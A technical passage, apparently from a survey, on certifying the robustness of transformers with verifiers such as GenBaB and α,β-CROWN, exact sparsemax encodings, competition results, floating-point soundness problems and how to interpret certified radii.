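Over the whole ball, the second bound is lowest at x = −1, where it equals 2.5. But x = −1 does not belong to the second case, which requires x ≥ 0. The verifier can use this condition by subtracting βz₂ from the bound, where β ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier. Because z₂ is nonnegative in this case, 2x + 4.5 − βz₂ is never higher than 2x + 4.5, so it remains a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the terms in x cancel and the bound becomes 4.5, the true minimum for this case. The verifier tunes β by gradient descent along with the slopes α, and α,β-CROWN is named after these two sets of parameters.

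One split therefore raises the overall bound from 1.25 to the exact value, 1.5. The units have only finitely many combinations of states, so branch and bound eventually settles any ReLU problem, though it may take far too long.

### Why products and exponentials are harder

A product of two variables is not linear on any rectangle, however small, and halving one factor's range only halves the average gap between the product and a McCormick plane. Reducing that gap to a hundredth by splitting both factors' ranges evenly takes 10 × 10 = 100 rectangles for a single product. The gap shrinks faster for the exponential, where halving the input range divides the gap between chord and tangent by about four, but it never reaches zero.

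Splitting can still finish a proof, because the verifier only needs a positive bound. Suppose that the margin in the example is 2.5 − xy, with a true minimum of 1.375. On the full rectangle, the best plane gives a lower bound of −0.5. Splitting x at 1 is enough:

| Case | Upper plane on xy | Highest value for any w | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x + y/2 + 1/2 | 2 | 0.5 |
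| 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | 7x/3 + 7y/6 − 13/6 | 1.33 | 1.17 |

Both bounds are positive, even though y keeps its full range from −1 to 3 in each case. A smaller true margin would need more splits, and if the lowest margin were exactly zero, any finite number of splits might be too few. The number of ReLUs limits how many splits a ReLU network can need, but there is no such limit for products.

### How GenBaB splits a transformer

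GenBaB, the system of Shi, Jin and colleagues, works as follows.

1. Bound the margin without splitting. If the bound is positive, stop. Otherwise, store the linear functions of the input that bound each intermediate number.
2. Take a batch of unproved cases from a pool. Each case is a list of ranges for the intermediate numbers, and the pool starts with a single case.
3. In each case, choose one number and a split point p, and replace its range [l, u] by [l, p] and [p, u].
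4. Redraw the lines and planes of the operations that use this number, enforce the split with a Lagrange multiplier, and bound the margin again.
5. Discard the cases with a positive bound and return the others to the pool. Stop when the pool is empty or the time runs out.

GenBaB splits the numbers that enter nonlinear operations rather than the operations themselves, because one number can enter several operations. In a sentence of 32 words, each query entry is a factor in 32 products, so one split narrows 32 rectangles. To save time, the verifier leaves all other intermediate bounds, such as the range of y in the example, unchanged.

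GenBaB chooses the split point p that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides of the split. For an exponential on the range from 0 to 1.8, this area is 1.92 without a split, 0.50 after a split in the middle, and 0.47 after the best split, at about 1.03. Repeating this calculation during verification would be slow, so GenBaB prepares a table in advance for ranges between −5 and 5. During verification, it looks up the nearest entry, and splits in the middle if the table has no valid one. Preparing the table took about 12 minutes for the vision transformers, and the same table is used for every image.

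Products don't need the table, because splitting at the midpoint always minimizes the volume between the two planes. On a rectangle with widths W_x and W_y, that volume is ½W_x²W_y². Splitting W_x into parts a and b reduces the total to ½(a² + b²)W_y², which is smallest when a = b. The table matters only for functions such as the exponential, the reciprocal and GELU.

Choosing which number to split is harder, because a transformer has thousands of candidates and computing a full bound for each would take too long. Shi, Jin and colleagues estimate the result of each split with a rule they call bound propagation with shortcuts. A split changes only the relaxations of the operations that use the number directly, so the verifier redoes that one step of the backward pass to get a bound on the margin that is linear in the candidate number. It then replaces the number with its stored linear function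 of the input, skipping every layer in between, and minimizes the resulting bound over the ball. BaBSR, an older rule for ReLU networks, discards the linear terms instead of carrying them to the input.

Both choices improved the results on most feed-forward networks. On a GELU network with four layers of 100 units, α,β-CROWN verified 44 of 100 hard images without splitting. Splitting in the middle with a generalised BaBSR raised this to 64, the new rule raised it to 74, and the table of split points raised it to 82. But with 500 units per layer, the simplest form of splitting verified 39 images, as many as the full method.

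### Results on vision transformers

Tuned relaxations settled only 22 of the 300 hard CIFAR-10 cases described earlier. The next table adds the results of splitting, with a limit of 300 seconds per case on one graphics card.

| Model | Cases | DeepT | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
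| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| Total | 300 | 2 | 22 | 235 | 242 |

Splitting verified 220 additional cases. ReLU splits alone were enough for 213 of them, and also splitting products, exponentials and quotients added the other seven. Once a verifier can bound attention, ordinary ReLU branching in the feed-forward part therefore provides nearly all of the benefit. One likely reason is that a ReLU split completely removes that ReLU's relaxation error, while splitting one factor only reduces the errors of a few products among thousands.

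Splitting also gave only small gains on LSTMs, which multiply uncertain numbers but contain no ReLUs. It raised the number of verified cases from 82 to 84 of 98 on a digit classifier, and from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14 of 100 on two CIFAR-10 models. Splitting helped the GELU network greatly, so smooth functions of one variable do not by themselves explain the small gains. The depth of the recurrence may also limit them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of multiplication.

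Shi, Jin and colleagues list squares and square roots among the operations in their vision transformers, which suggests that the models keep the division in layer normalisation. If so, certificates are still possible for small models with this division at a perturbation of 1/255, although the earlier results show how much it can loosen the bounds.

They also ran GenBaB on three attention networks from Wei and colleagues, who developed the convex softmax curves. The table gives the number of digit images, out of 500, verified at ε = 0.02. The last column gives the number of images on which an attack failed, which is the most that any sound verifier could verify.

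| Network | Wei and colleagues | No splitting | GenBaB | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

On the medium network, splitting closes most of the gap between the verification and attack results. On the large one, 250 images remain undecided, and before splitting, the convex curves did better than tuned lines and planes. Splitting therefore still needs a good relaxation of softmax. Vertex-CROWN's exact softmax step is worth trying first, because on two small attention blocks it did at least as well as branch and bound in a fraction of the time.

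### How competing tools compare

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test from an annual competition, comparing seven tools on hardware of equal cost. Tools earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one.

One benchmark consists of two vision transformers for CIFAR-10, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The first has two layers and divides the image into 4 patches, and the second has three layers and 16 patches. Both have three heads, use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation, and classify about 60 per cent of images correctly. The second also had a small IBP term in its training objective. Each model came with 100 images, a perturbation of 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds per image. Only three tools verified any of them:

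| Tool | Main method | Verified, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | 125 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 83 |
| NeuralSAT | Linear bounds with clause learning from logic solvers | 67 |

The α,β-CROWN team designed this benchmark and removed the images that a CROWN-like method could already verify. The counts therefore cover only hard cases, and the selection may favour tools whose strengths differ from plain CROWN's.

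No tool lost points for a wrong answer on these models, but this is weak evidence of soundness. A false proof goes unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample, and the designers had removed nearly every image on which a strong attack found one. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, tests for false proofs using ReLU networks whose counterexamples are hard to find. All 50 of its properties are false, yet NeuralSAT reported 12 as proved and another tool, CORA, 18. α,β-CROWN, whose team also designed SoundnessBench, found all 50 counterexamples. It is unclear whether NeuralSAT's bugs affect its transformer results.

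Two other benchmarks include vision transformers among their models, and both are much easier to verify. One covers image generators with up to 68 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each solved all 21 cases. The other covers a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and six of the seven tools solved all 60 cases. The number of uncertain inputs can matter more than the number of parameters. The image generators have only five uncertain inputs and the taxiing network has four, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input region itself, which narrows every range in the network at once.

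The 2025 counts are not the latest, because the tools competed again in Lisbon in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The tools' developers again chose their own parameters, so a user without that expertise may verify fewer cases.

### Replacing softmax with sparsemax

Exact methods need a model built from operations they can encode. The standard replacement for softmax is sparsemax, which returns the point closest to the score vector among all vectors of nonnegative weights that sum to one. It subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

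pᵢ = max(uᵢ − τ, 0), with τ chosen so that the weights sum to one.

For the scores 1, 0.8 and −0.5, sparsemax subtracts a threshold of 0.4 and replaces negative results with zero, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Softmax would give 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11. As long as the same scores stay above the threshold, the sparsemax weights are linear functions of the scores. Sparsemax therefore consists of finitely many linear pieces, like a ReLU network.

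In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) turn a sparsemax transformer into an optimisation problem with integer variables and quadratic constraints, encoding sparsemax in four steps. They then use the solver Gurobi to search for the closest input that changes the prediction.

1. A square matrix of zeros and ones, with exactly one 1 in each row and column, sorts the scores u into û₁ ≥ û₂ ≥ … ≥ û_D.
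2. For each k, the quantity ρₖ = 1 + kûₖ − (û₁ + … + ûₖ) is positive exactly when the k-th largest score receives a nonzero weight. A variable ζₖ, equal to 0 or 1, records this. The constraints ρₖ ≤ ζₖ and −ρₖ + η ≤ Mₖ(1 − ζₖ) force the right value, where η is 10⁻⁶ and Mₖ is a sufficiently large constant.
3. The sum of the ζₖ is the number K of nonzero weights. The threshold satisfies Kτ = (û₁ + … + û_K) − 1, which is a quadratic constraint because K and τ are both unknown.
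4. Each weight is max(uᵢ − τ, 0), which the solver handles like a ReLU.

Interval bounds still help in this exact method. If all scores lie within a range narrower than 1/(k − 1), then ρₖ is positive, so ζₖ is fixed at 1 and the solver doesn't need to branch on it. Otherwise, narrower ranges allow a smaller Mₖ and so a tighter formulation.

A transformer with sparsemax still multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and the encoding keeps these products as quadratic constraints. Gurobi in effect performs branch and bound on them. It relaxes the products with McCormick planes and splits their ranges until the remaining error is within its tolerance, so the method is exact only up to that tolerance.

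### Sizes, times and a comparison that needs exactness

Liao and colleagues tested the method on a lane-departure warning model, which takes ten time steps of 14 driving measurements and predicts whether a car will leave its lane within a second. The model has one layer, with two four-dimensional attention heads, a feed-forward block eight units wide, and normalisation without the division. Although the model was small and only the measurements at the last time step could vary, the problem had about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables.

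Two changes speed up the search. The first is to compute exact intervals for each sparsemax weight by setting that weight's score to one end of its range and all the other scores to the opposite end of theirs. The second is to search rings of increasing radius around the original input, since counterexamples tend to be close to it. If time runs out, the rings already searched still give a certified radius. The table shows solving times in seconds for five inputs, with a limit of one hour per search.

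| Method | Mean | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain encoding | 2,367 | 3,603 |
| With sparsemax intervals | 950 | 2,937 |
| With rings of width 0.005 | 278 | 1,277 |
| With sparsemax intervals and rings of width 0.01 | 223 | 644 |

The tenfold speed-up is only a rough estimate because it is based on five inputs, and the best ring width varied between them. Sparsemax did not reduce accuracy. With the same normalisation, the one-layer sparsemax model predicted the direction correctly in 98.3 per cent of cases and the softmax model in 98.0 per cent.

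Exact distances allowed a fair comparison between architectures. Liao and colleagues trained five transformers and five similar-sized ReLU networks without attention, and checked each on 20 inputs with a 1-norm perturbation of 0.01. The ReLU networks were robust in all 100 checks and the transformers in 69. A relaxation could not support this conclusion, because its looser bounds for attention would make the transformers look less robust even if the models were equally robust. A separate test with one model of each kind gave a closer result, with the transformer more robust on 26 of 60 inputs, less robust on 32 and equally robust on two.

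### Solver-checkable transformers

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) changes more of the architecture. It replaces softmax with sparsemax, GELU with LeakyReLU, and layer normalisation with an operation called Signed L1 BandNorm. LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant, whereas ReLU sets them to zero.

BandNorm controls the size of a row without dividing by its standard deviation. It subtracts the mean and separates the positive deviations from the negative ones. If the absolute values on one side sum to more than an upper limit, BandNorm subtracts a threshold from them and sets negative results to zero, as sparsemax does. With an upper limit of 2, for example, the deviations (3, 1, −4) become (2, 0, −2). If one side's sum is below a lower limit, BandNorm raises that side's nonzero entries by a limited amount. It then recombines the two sides, subtracts the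 mean again, and applies a trained gain and bias. Every step is piecewise linear, so BandNorm has nothing like the huge reciprocals of layer normalisation.

Somani trained such a model with about 8,000 parameters on two tasks, choosing the right closing quotation mark and choosing the right closing bracket. The proofs concern circuits, small parts of the model that perform one task when the rest contributes zero. The quotation circuit has three connections and the bracket circuit six. For each, a solver proved four properties over all 128 inputs of the task:

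- The circuit always chooses the same token as a simple reference program.
- Changing irrelevant tokens never changes the choice.
- Removing any one connection changes the choice on at least one input.
- The choice survives every small change to the vector that enters the final normalisation.

Somani acknowledges that running all 128 inputs would establish the first property without a solver. The last property covers infinitely many perturbations, but these are applied after all the attention layers, so the proof avoids the products that make an embedding perturbation hard to certify.

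Somani also trained the architecture at the size of the smallest GPT-2 to measure how much the changes worsen its predictions. The first column gives the prediction loss on web text, and the second gives the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on Wikipedia articles. Lower is better in both.

| Model | Loss, web text | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 3.134 | 52.98 |
| Sparsemax only | 3.197 | 55.72 |
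| BandNorm only | 3.318 | 61.89 |
| All three changes | 3.330 | 62.11 |

The full change raises perplexity on Wikipedia by 17 per cent, mostly because of BandNorm. Removing normalisation seems to hurt performance less. Baroni and colleagues, whom Somani cites, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL without any layer normalisation, and its loss rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.18 for BandNorm. The models differ in size and training procedure, but the gap is large.

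Direct proofs at GPT-2 scale were infeasible because the query-key products and the branches of sparsemax and BandNorm made the problem too large. A later version of the paper therefore replaces a selected attention mechanism with a short symbolic program that picks positions by rule, which eliminates its query-key products. Somani then proved the same four properties of a three-connection quotation circuit for 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. For a fixed prompt, the sign of every number entering a LeakyReLU is known, so the calculation is exact arithmetic and requires no search. The proof covers only the altered model on those prompts, not the original GPT-2.

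### A looser proof or a different model

Changing the architecture is most attractive for a small model that has not been trained yet, such as a lane-departure monitor. For such a model, sparsemax does not measurably reduce accuracy, and an exact solver can return the true distance to the nearest failure. For a trained model already in use, a proof about a sparsemax replacement does not apply to the original, so relaxation with branch and bound is the practical choice.

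The exact methods have not been shown to scale better than branch and bound. The exact solver took minutes per input on the lane-departure model, which has about 1,600 neurons, with one time step perturbed. GenBaB settled 242 of 300 hard cases on softmax models, with all 3,072 input values uncertain and five minutes per case. The tasks differ, since GenBaB checks a fixed perturbation and the exact solver searches for the closest counterexample. Even so, piecewise-linear operations alone do not make a transformer easy to verify while the products remain.

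A developer can change only some parts of a transformer. The competition models, for example, keep softmax and replace only layer normalisation. Replacing softmax with sparsemax as well might make branch and bound more effective, because splits could remove the error in the attention weights entirely, as they do for ReLU. None of these papers tests GenBaB on a sparsemax transformer.

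## Judging a transformer certificate

Papers on transformer verification usually report either a certified radius or the percentage of inputs certified at a fixed perturbation size. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the inputs, the region and the attack they compare against.

### Comparing a certified radius with an attack

A verifier finds a certified radius by binary search. In the earlier product example, where x = 1 + w and y = 1 − 2w, the search can start with a range from 0 to 2. With fixed planes, the proof fails at ε = 1, succeeds at 0.5, fails at 0.75 and succeeds at 0.625. Each run halves the range, so after 15 runs it is 0.00006 wide and contains the certified radius of about 0.73.

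A proof can also fail because the bounds are loose, so an upper limit on the true radius has to come from an attack, which searches for an input with a different prediction. If the attack finds one at distance D, the true radius lies between the certified radius and D.

Shi and colleagues ran the first tests on transformers in 2020. Their attack was to substitute the nearest vocabulary word that flips the prediction. The table gives the average certified radius as a percentage of the average distance to that word, for ten correctly classified sentences per dataset.

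| Dataset | Norm | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Yelp | 2 | 48 | 14 | 7 |
| Yelp | ∞ | 27 | 8 | 3 |
| SST | 1 | 30 | 24 | 13 |
| SST | 2 | 69 | 50 | 29 |
| SST | ∞ | 32 | 23 | 13 |

The percentage falls with depth in every row. Shi and colleagues note that in earlier work on feed-forward networks, certified radii were around a tenth of the upper limit.

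The low percentages in the 1-norm are probably due to a weak attack as well as loose bounds. On Yelp, the nearest words that flip the prediction are about 14 times as far away in the 1-norm as in the 2-norm. The maximum ratio for vectors of 256 numbers is 16, and a ratio this close to it means the change is spread over nearly all the coordinates. An attack designed for the 1-norm could concentrate the change in the few coordinates that matter most, and might flip the prediction at a much shorter distance. Following the gradient inside the ball would therefore give a more informative limit than substituting whole words.

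The table also averages over word positions. To know that no single word in a sentence can change the prediction, one needs the smallest radius over all positions. For the three-layer Yelp model, the smallest radius is 0.042 in the 2-norm, compared with an average of 0.072.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat this comparison by depth. Liu and colleagues judge BuFFeT by its certified radius and running time, and these measures show that it improves on the baseline but not how much further it could improve. The closest recent figures come from *Vertex-Softmax*, which varies the number of scores per attention row on generated problems with ε = 0.02. It defines the gap as the lowest margin that an attack found minus the certified lower bound.

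| Scores per row | Lowest margin found by attack | Certified lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.254 | −0.202 | 0.456 |
| 16 | 0.093 | −0.428 | 0.521 |
| 128 | 0.011 | −0.532 | 0.543 |

As the row grows from 4 to 128 scores, the certified bound falls by 0.33. The margin that the attack found falls by 0.24, so the gap between the two grows by only 0.09. This suggests that longer rows are harder to certify here mainly because their true margins are smaller, not because the verifier becomes much looser.

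### Which inputs the percentage counts

A certified rate can be a share of all test images or only of those the model classifies correctly. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images with ε = 0.005, the combined method in *Vertex-Softmax* certified 15.0 per cent of all test images. The model's accuracy was 34.6 per cent, so the method certified 15.0/34.6, or 43 per cent, of the correctly classified images. The paper's MNIST patch results are also shares of correctly classified images, and multiplying such rates by the model's accuracy makes them roughly comparable with rates for all test images.

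The lower rate is more useful to someone deploying the model, because it is the share of inputs on which the answer is both correct and provably stable. The higher rate leaves out the model's own mistakes, so it is more informative about the verifier.

A certificate does not by itself imply that the model's answer is correct. Liu and colleagues define robustness relative to the class the model predicts for the original input, so if that prediction is wrong, a certificate guarantees that the model gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball.

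Some benchmarks also select inputs by difficulty, as the 2025 competition's vision-transformer benchmark did, so their success rates do not apply to a random sample of images.

### How much of the input can change

Most certificates for language tasks cover changes to only one word. Running the verifier at every position of a 32-word sentence covers a change to any one word, but not to two at once. The sentence has 496 pairs of positions and 4,960 triples, and each needs its own run unless the perturbation region allows all the words to change together. The certified radius also shrinks as more words are perturbed.

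Image results usually let every pixel move, so an image radius of 0.02 and a word radius of 0.5 are not comparable. Even for one model, the radius depends on the norm. The one-layer Yelp model has 256 coordinates per word, so its average 2-norm radius of 0.483 guarantees a box with a half-width of 0.483/√256, or 0.030. Verifying the box directly gave a half-width of 0.043.

### Whether the region contains real sentences

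Few points in a ball around a word's embedding correspond to a word, whereas every point in a box around an image is also an image. If the ball contains no word except the original, the certificate covers only one real sentence, which a single run of the model could have checked. Casadio argues in *ANTONIO* that such a result gives no more assurance than measuring accuracy. A reader can check whether a word-level certificate covers any other words by listing the vocabulary words within the certified radius.

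One reply is to use a finite set of substitutions, as in the synonym tests of auto_LiRPA and DeepT. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, instead build regions around whole sentences:

1. Start with a sentence, such as a question asking whether the speaker is a chatbot.
2. Generate variants with typos, changed words or different phrasing.
3. Turn each variant into a vector of 30 numbers.
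4. Rotate the axes to follow the directions in which the sentences vary most, and draw the smallest box around the variants.

Each sentence becomes a single vector whatever its length, so the box, unlike a ball around one word's embedding, can include variants with added or missing words. The next table compares these boxes with ordinary boxes of half-width ε. ERAN is a relaxation-based verifier, and Marabou is an exact solver developed from Reluplex. All figures are percentages.

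| Dataset | Region around each sentence | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | New variants inside the regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot questions | ε = 0.005 | 88.7 | – | 2.0 |
| Chatbot questions | ε = 0.05 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 38.5 |
| Chatbot questions | Box around word changes | 1.8 | 11.7 | 47.7 |
| Medical questions | ε = 0.005 | 97.9 | – | 0.1 |
| Medical questions | ε = 0.05 | 5.0 | 38.0 | 28.5 |
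| Medical questions | Box around rephrasings | 50.1 | 61.6 | 28.7 |

The smallest boxes are easy to verify but contain almost no new sentences. The boxes built from variants do better than ordinary boxes with ε = 0.05 in every column because their shape fits the sentences better. Size doesn't explain the difference, since on medical questions their average volume is 200 times as large, yet ERAN verifies ten times as many.

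The last column includes regions that the verifier failed to prove, so it does not show how many variants a proof covers. For example, a single large box around the chatbot questions contains 51 per cent of the variants, but ERAN cannot verify it. The new variants also come from the same types of edit as the boxes, which favours this method.

A region can also include sentences with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues used the language model Vicuna to rephrase a question about whether the speaker was human, and one of the rephrasings was about enjoying conversation instead. If a verified box contains both the original and this rephrasing, the proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies the rephrasing.

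The classifier in these tests is a two-layer network, not a transformer, and the proof does not cover the program that turns sentences into vectors. Liu and colleagues suggest using BuFFeT as the verifier in this kind of pipeline, but their experiments use balls around single words.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Soundness proofs for verifiers usually assume real arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Vertex-Softmax* acknowledges that its theorems hold for real arithmetic, while its main results come from ordinary floating-point runs.

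Because of rounding, the order of addition can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again, because the next representable number is 2²⁴ + 2. Adding 512 ones together, then adding 2²⁴ and subtracting it again, gives 512, but starting with 2²⁴, adding the ones individually and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0. The order a deployed network uses depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes together.

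Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid backdoors in a ReLU digit classifier using sums whose floating-point results depend on the precision and order of addition. One of their networks classified 98.1 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1 per cent in 32-bit. They tested eight verifiers on four types of backdoor, and every verifier missed at least two. Rounding outward inside the verifier is not enough to rule out such backdoors, because it covers the real-number result and one order of addition but not every order.

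These attacks require a planted backdoor, and one of the two types that every verifier missed never activated in the eight environments tested, so they do not show that ordinary models often behave this way. But smaller rounding errors can matter near the certified radius, where binary search stops with a lower bound on the margin just above zero. Reporting a slightly smaller radius, at which the bound is clearly positive, leaves room for such errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding errors to show that two verifiers were unsound.

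According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits, so a proof and a counterexample for the same case could both count as correct. The 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the region. If its output misses the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

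A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs and an incorrect one on 3 per cent, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

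Even a single activation function can behave differently in floating point than in real arithmetic. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), should never decrease as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994.

### Checking the verifier itself

A verifier can be wrong even without rounding errors, either because a formula is wrong, like GaLileo's printed softmax bounds, or because the code implements the formula incorrectly.

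*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a system that checks the formulas. The developer writes each relaxation rule in a small dedicated language, in which DeepPoly's rules for affine maps and ReLUs take 20 lines. ProveSound then has to show that whenever an operation's inputs lie within their bounds, its output lies within the bounds the rule produces.

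A verifier's rule must be sound for every possible network, so ProveSound works with a symbolic fragment that represents any part of any network to which the rule could apply. A solver searches for values that would break the rule, and if none exist, the rule is sound for networks of any depth. The operations ProveSound covers include multiplying two neurons, which attention requires. ProveSound checks only the rule's mathematics, so the verifier's code can still contain bugs.

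In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) test finished verification programs. They train networks to give a wrong answer at a secret point near an input, and use adversarial training to remove other errors that an attack could easily find. The benchmark has 26 networks, some of them vision transformers, with 206 of these hidden counterexamples. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

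Zhou and colleagues also note that Marabou reported proofs for every property in a vision-transformer benchmark in the 2023 competition. No participant found a counterexample to any of them, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

### How large the certified models are

BuFFeT's largest standard encoder has six layers, a hidden size of 512, and about 9.4 million weights excluding embeddings. Its certificates cover changes to one word. The 2025 competition included image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five uncertain inputs. Its vision transformers for CIFAR-10 had at most 76,000 parameters. In tests of GaLileo, zonotope verifiers handled networks with up to twelve layers.

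Shi and colleagues left BERT out of their 2020 experiments because they considered it too difficult to verify tightly. The model closest to BERT in BuFFeT's 2026 tests is TinyBERT, which has four layers, compared with 12 in BERT-base. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, about 19,000 times as many parameters as BuFFeT's largest encoder.

The number of products grows even faster, because it depends on the square of the input length. BuFFeT's six-layer encoder computes about 3.1 million query-key products for a 32-word sentence. GPT-3 computes about 2.5 trillion for its full context of 2,048 tokens, nearly 800,000 times as many.

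Text generation is also harder to verify than sentiment classification. A sentiment classifier chooses between two classes once, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. To prove that the model's whole answer stays the same, a verifier would have to show that the chosen token scores higher than every other token at each step.

### A checklist for reading a certificate

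- Does it cover the model in use, or a version with simplified normalisation or attention?
- Does the percentage refer to all inputs, correctly classified inputs or a selected set?
- How many words or pixels can change together, and in which norm?
- Which real words or sentences does the region contain?
- How far away is the nearest successful attack, and does that attack suit the norm?
- Is the lower bound on the margin well above the rounding error of the deployed model?
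- Has anyone checked the verifier's formulas and tested its code on hidden counterexamples?

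## Which other ReLU tools could be moved to attention, and what certified bounds are used for

Liu and colleagues suggest that writing the product planes as a ReLU could allow more ReLU-network methods to be used for transformer verification. Slope tuning, which they transferred, only requires the line αz to be a valid lower bound for every α between 0 and 1, which is true for any ReLU. Other tools have stricter requirements. Branch and bound needs each half of a split to be linear, most cutting planes need units with two states, and semidefinite relaxations need functions that quadratic equations can describe.

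### Splitting on the new ReLU

Splitting an ordinary ReLU at zero removes its relaxation error. The new ReLU, however, describes only an upper bound on the product, and a short derivation shows that splitting it leaves the main error in place.

If the rectangle is rescaled so that the factors become s and t, both between −1 and 1, the upper planes on st are 1 + s − t and 1 − s + t. The new ReLU switches where they cross, at s = t. After the split, each half needs only one plane, but the centre of the rectangle lies on the dividing line and so belongs to both halves. The plane's height there is 1, while st is 0. In the original units, this gap is r_x r_y, the product of the half-widths, which is the same as before the split.

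No plane gives a tighter upper bound on either half, because each half is a triangle whose plane equals the product at all three corners. Any other concave upper bound is therefore at least as high throughout the triangle.

Splitting many of these ReLUs does not help either. With fixed intervals and a fully backward pass, tuned slopes already match a linear program that keeps both planes, and splitting only divides the set of points that program allows. A verifier that split every new ReLU but kept its intervals unchanged would therefore still be incomplete.

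In the earlier example with x = 1 + w, y = 1 − 2w and a margin of 2.5 − xy, the new ReLU switches at w = 0, where both planes equal 3. The lower bound on the margin therefore stays at −0.5. To finish the proof, the verifier must also narrow the intervals from which it builds the planes.

### Narrowing other intervals after a split

GenBaB narrows only the interval it splits, because recomputing all the others takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ReLU network with three hidden layers, where recomputing the intervals can take 10 seconds for each case. Its own method takes 0.3 seconds because it reuses linear functions that the verifier has already computed.

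Suppose a split requires some number z to be at least p. The stored upper function of z must then also be at least p, which gives a linear constraint on the input. The method uses this constraint in two ways:

- **Relaxed clipping** shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every point satisfying the constraint. The verifier then evaluates its stored functions on the smaller box, which can narrow every interval in the network.
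- **Complete clipping** finds the lowest or highest value of one stored function subject to the constraint itself. This reduces to choosing a single Lagrange multiplier, and sorting the points where the objective changes slope gives the exact answer. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time.

In the paper's worked example, z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7 are the inputs to two ReLUs, with x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1. Initially, the upper bound on z₂ is 5. In the case z₁ ≤ 0, relaxed clipping tightens the input bounds to x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 5/7, which lowers the upper bound on z₂ to −2.71. Complete clipping lowers it to −3. Both bounds are negative, so the second ReLU is inactive in this case and no longer needs a relaxation or a split.

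Neither kind of clipping depends on ReLU, so both can narrow the ranges of the factors in a product. In the example with x and y, splitting at w = 0 also splits x at the middle of its range. The table compares the resulting upper bounds on xy.

| Intervals used for the planes | Case w ≤ 0 | Case w ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 | 3 |
| Only x narrowed | 2 | 1.33 |
| Both x and y narrowed | 1.5 | 1 |
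| True maximum | 1.125 | 1 |

With clipping, splitting on the new ReLU would therefore be enough for the proof to succeed here. The gain is smaller when the perturbation has many coordinates. Suppose half of them move s and t in the same direction and half in opposite directions, all with equal weight. In the case s ≥ t, relaxed clipping changes nothing, because the constraint does not narrow any single coordinate's range. Complete clipping narrows s to [−½, 1] and t to [−1, ½], which reduces the gap at the centre by 44 per cent.

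Clip-and-Verify is the only tool in this group with a reported test on attention. On the competition's vision-transformer benchmark, it raised the share of verified images from 59 to 61 per cent. It also cut the average time per verified image from 22.0 to 10.8 seconds and the average number of cases from 150 to 85. On a benchmark of larger ReLU networks for CIFAR-100 images, it cut the number of cases by 90 per cent. Zhou and colleagues say in their conference slides that the method supports matrix multiplication and softmax, but they do not measure how much of the gain on the transformer comes from narrower bounds on products. They also did not test splits on the new ReLU, which BuFFeT introduced later.

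### Linking several ReLUs, or several products

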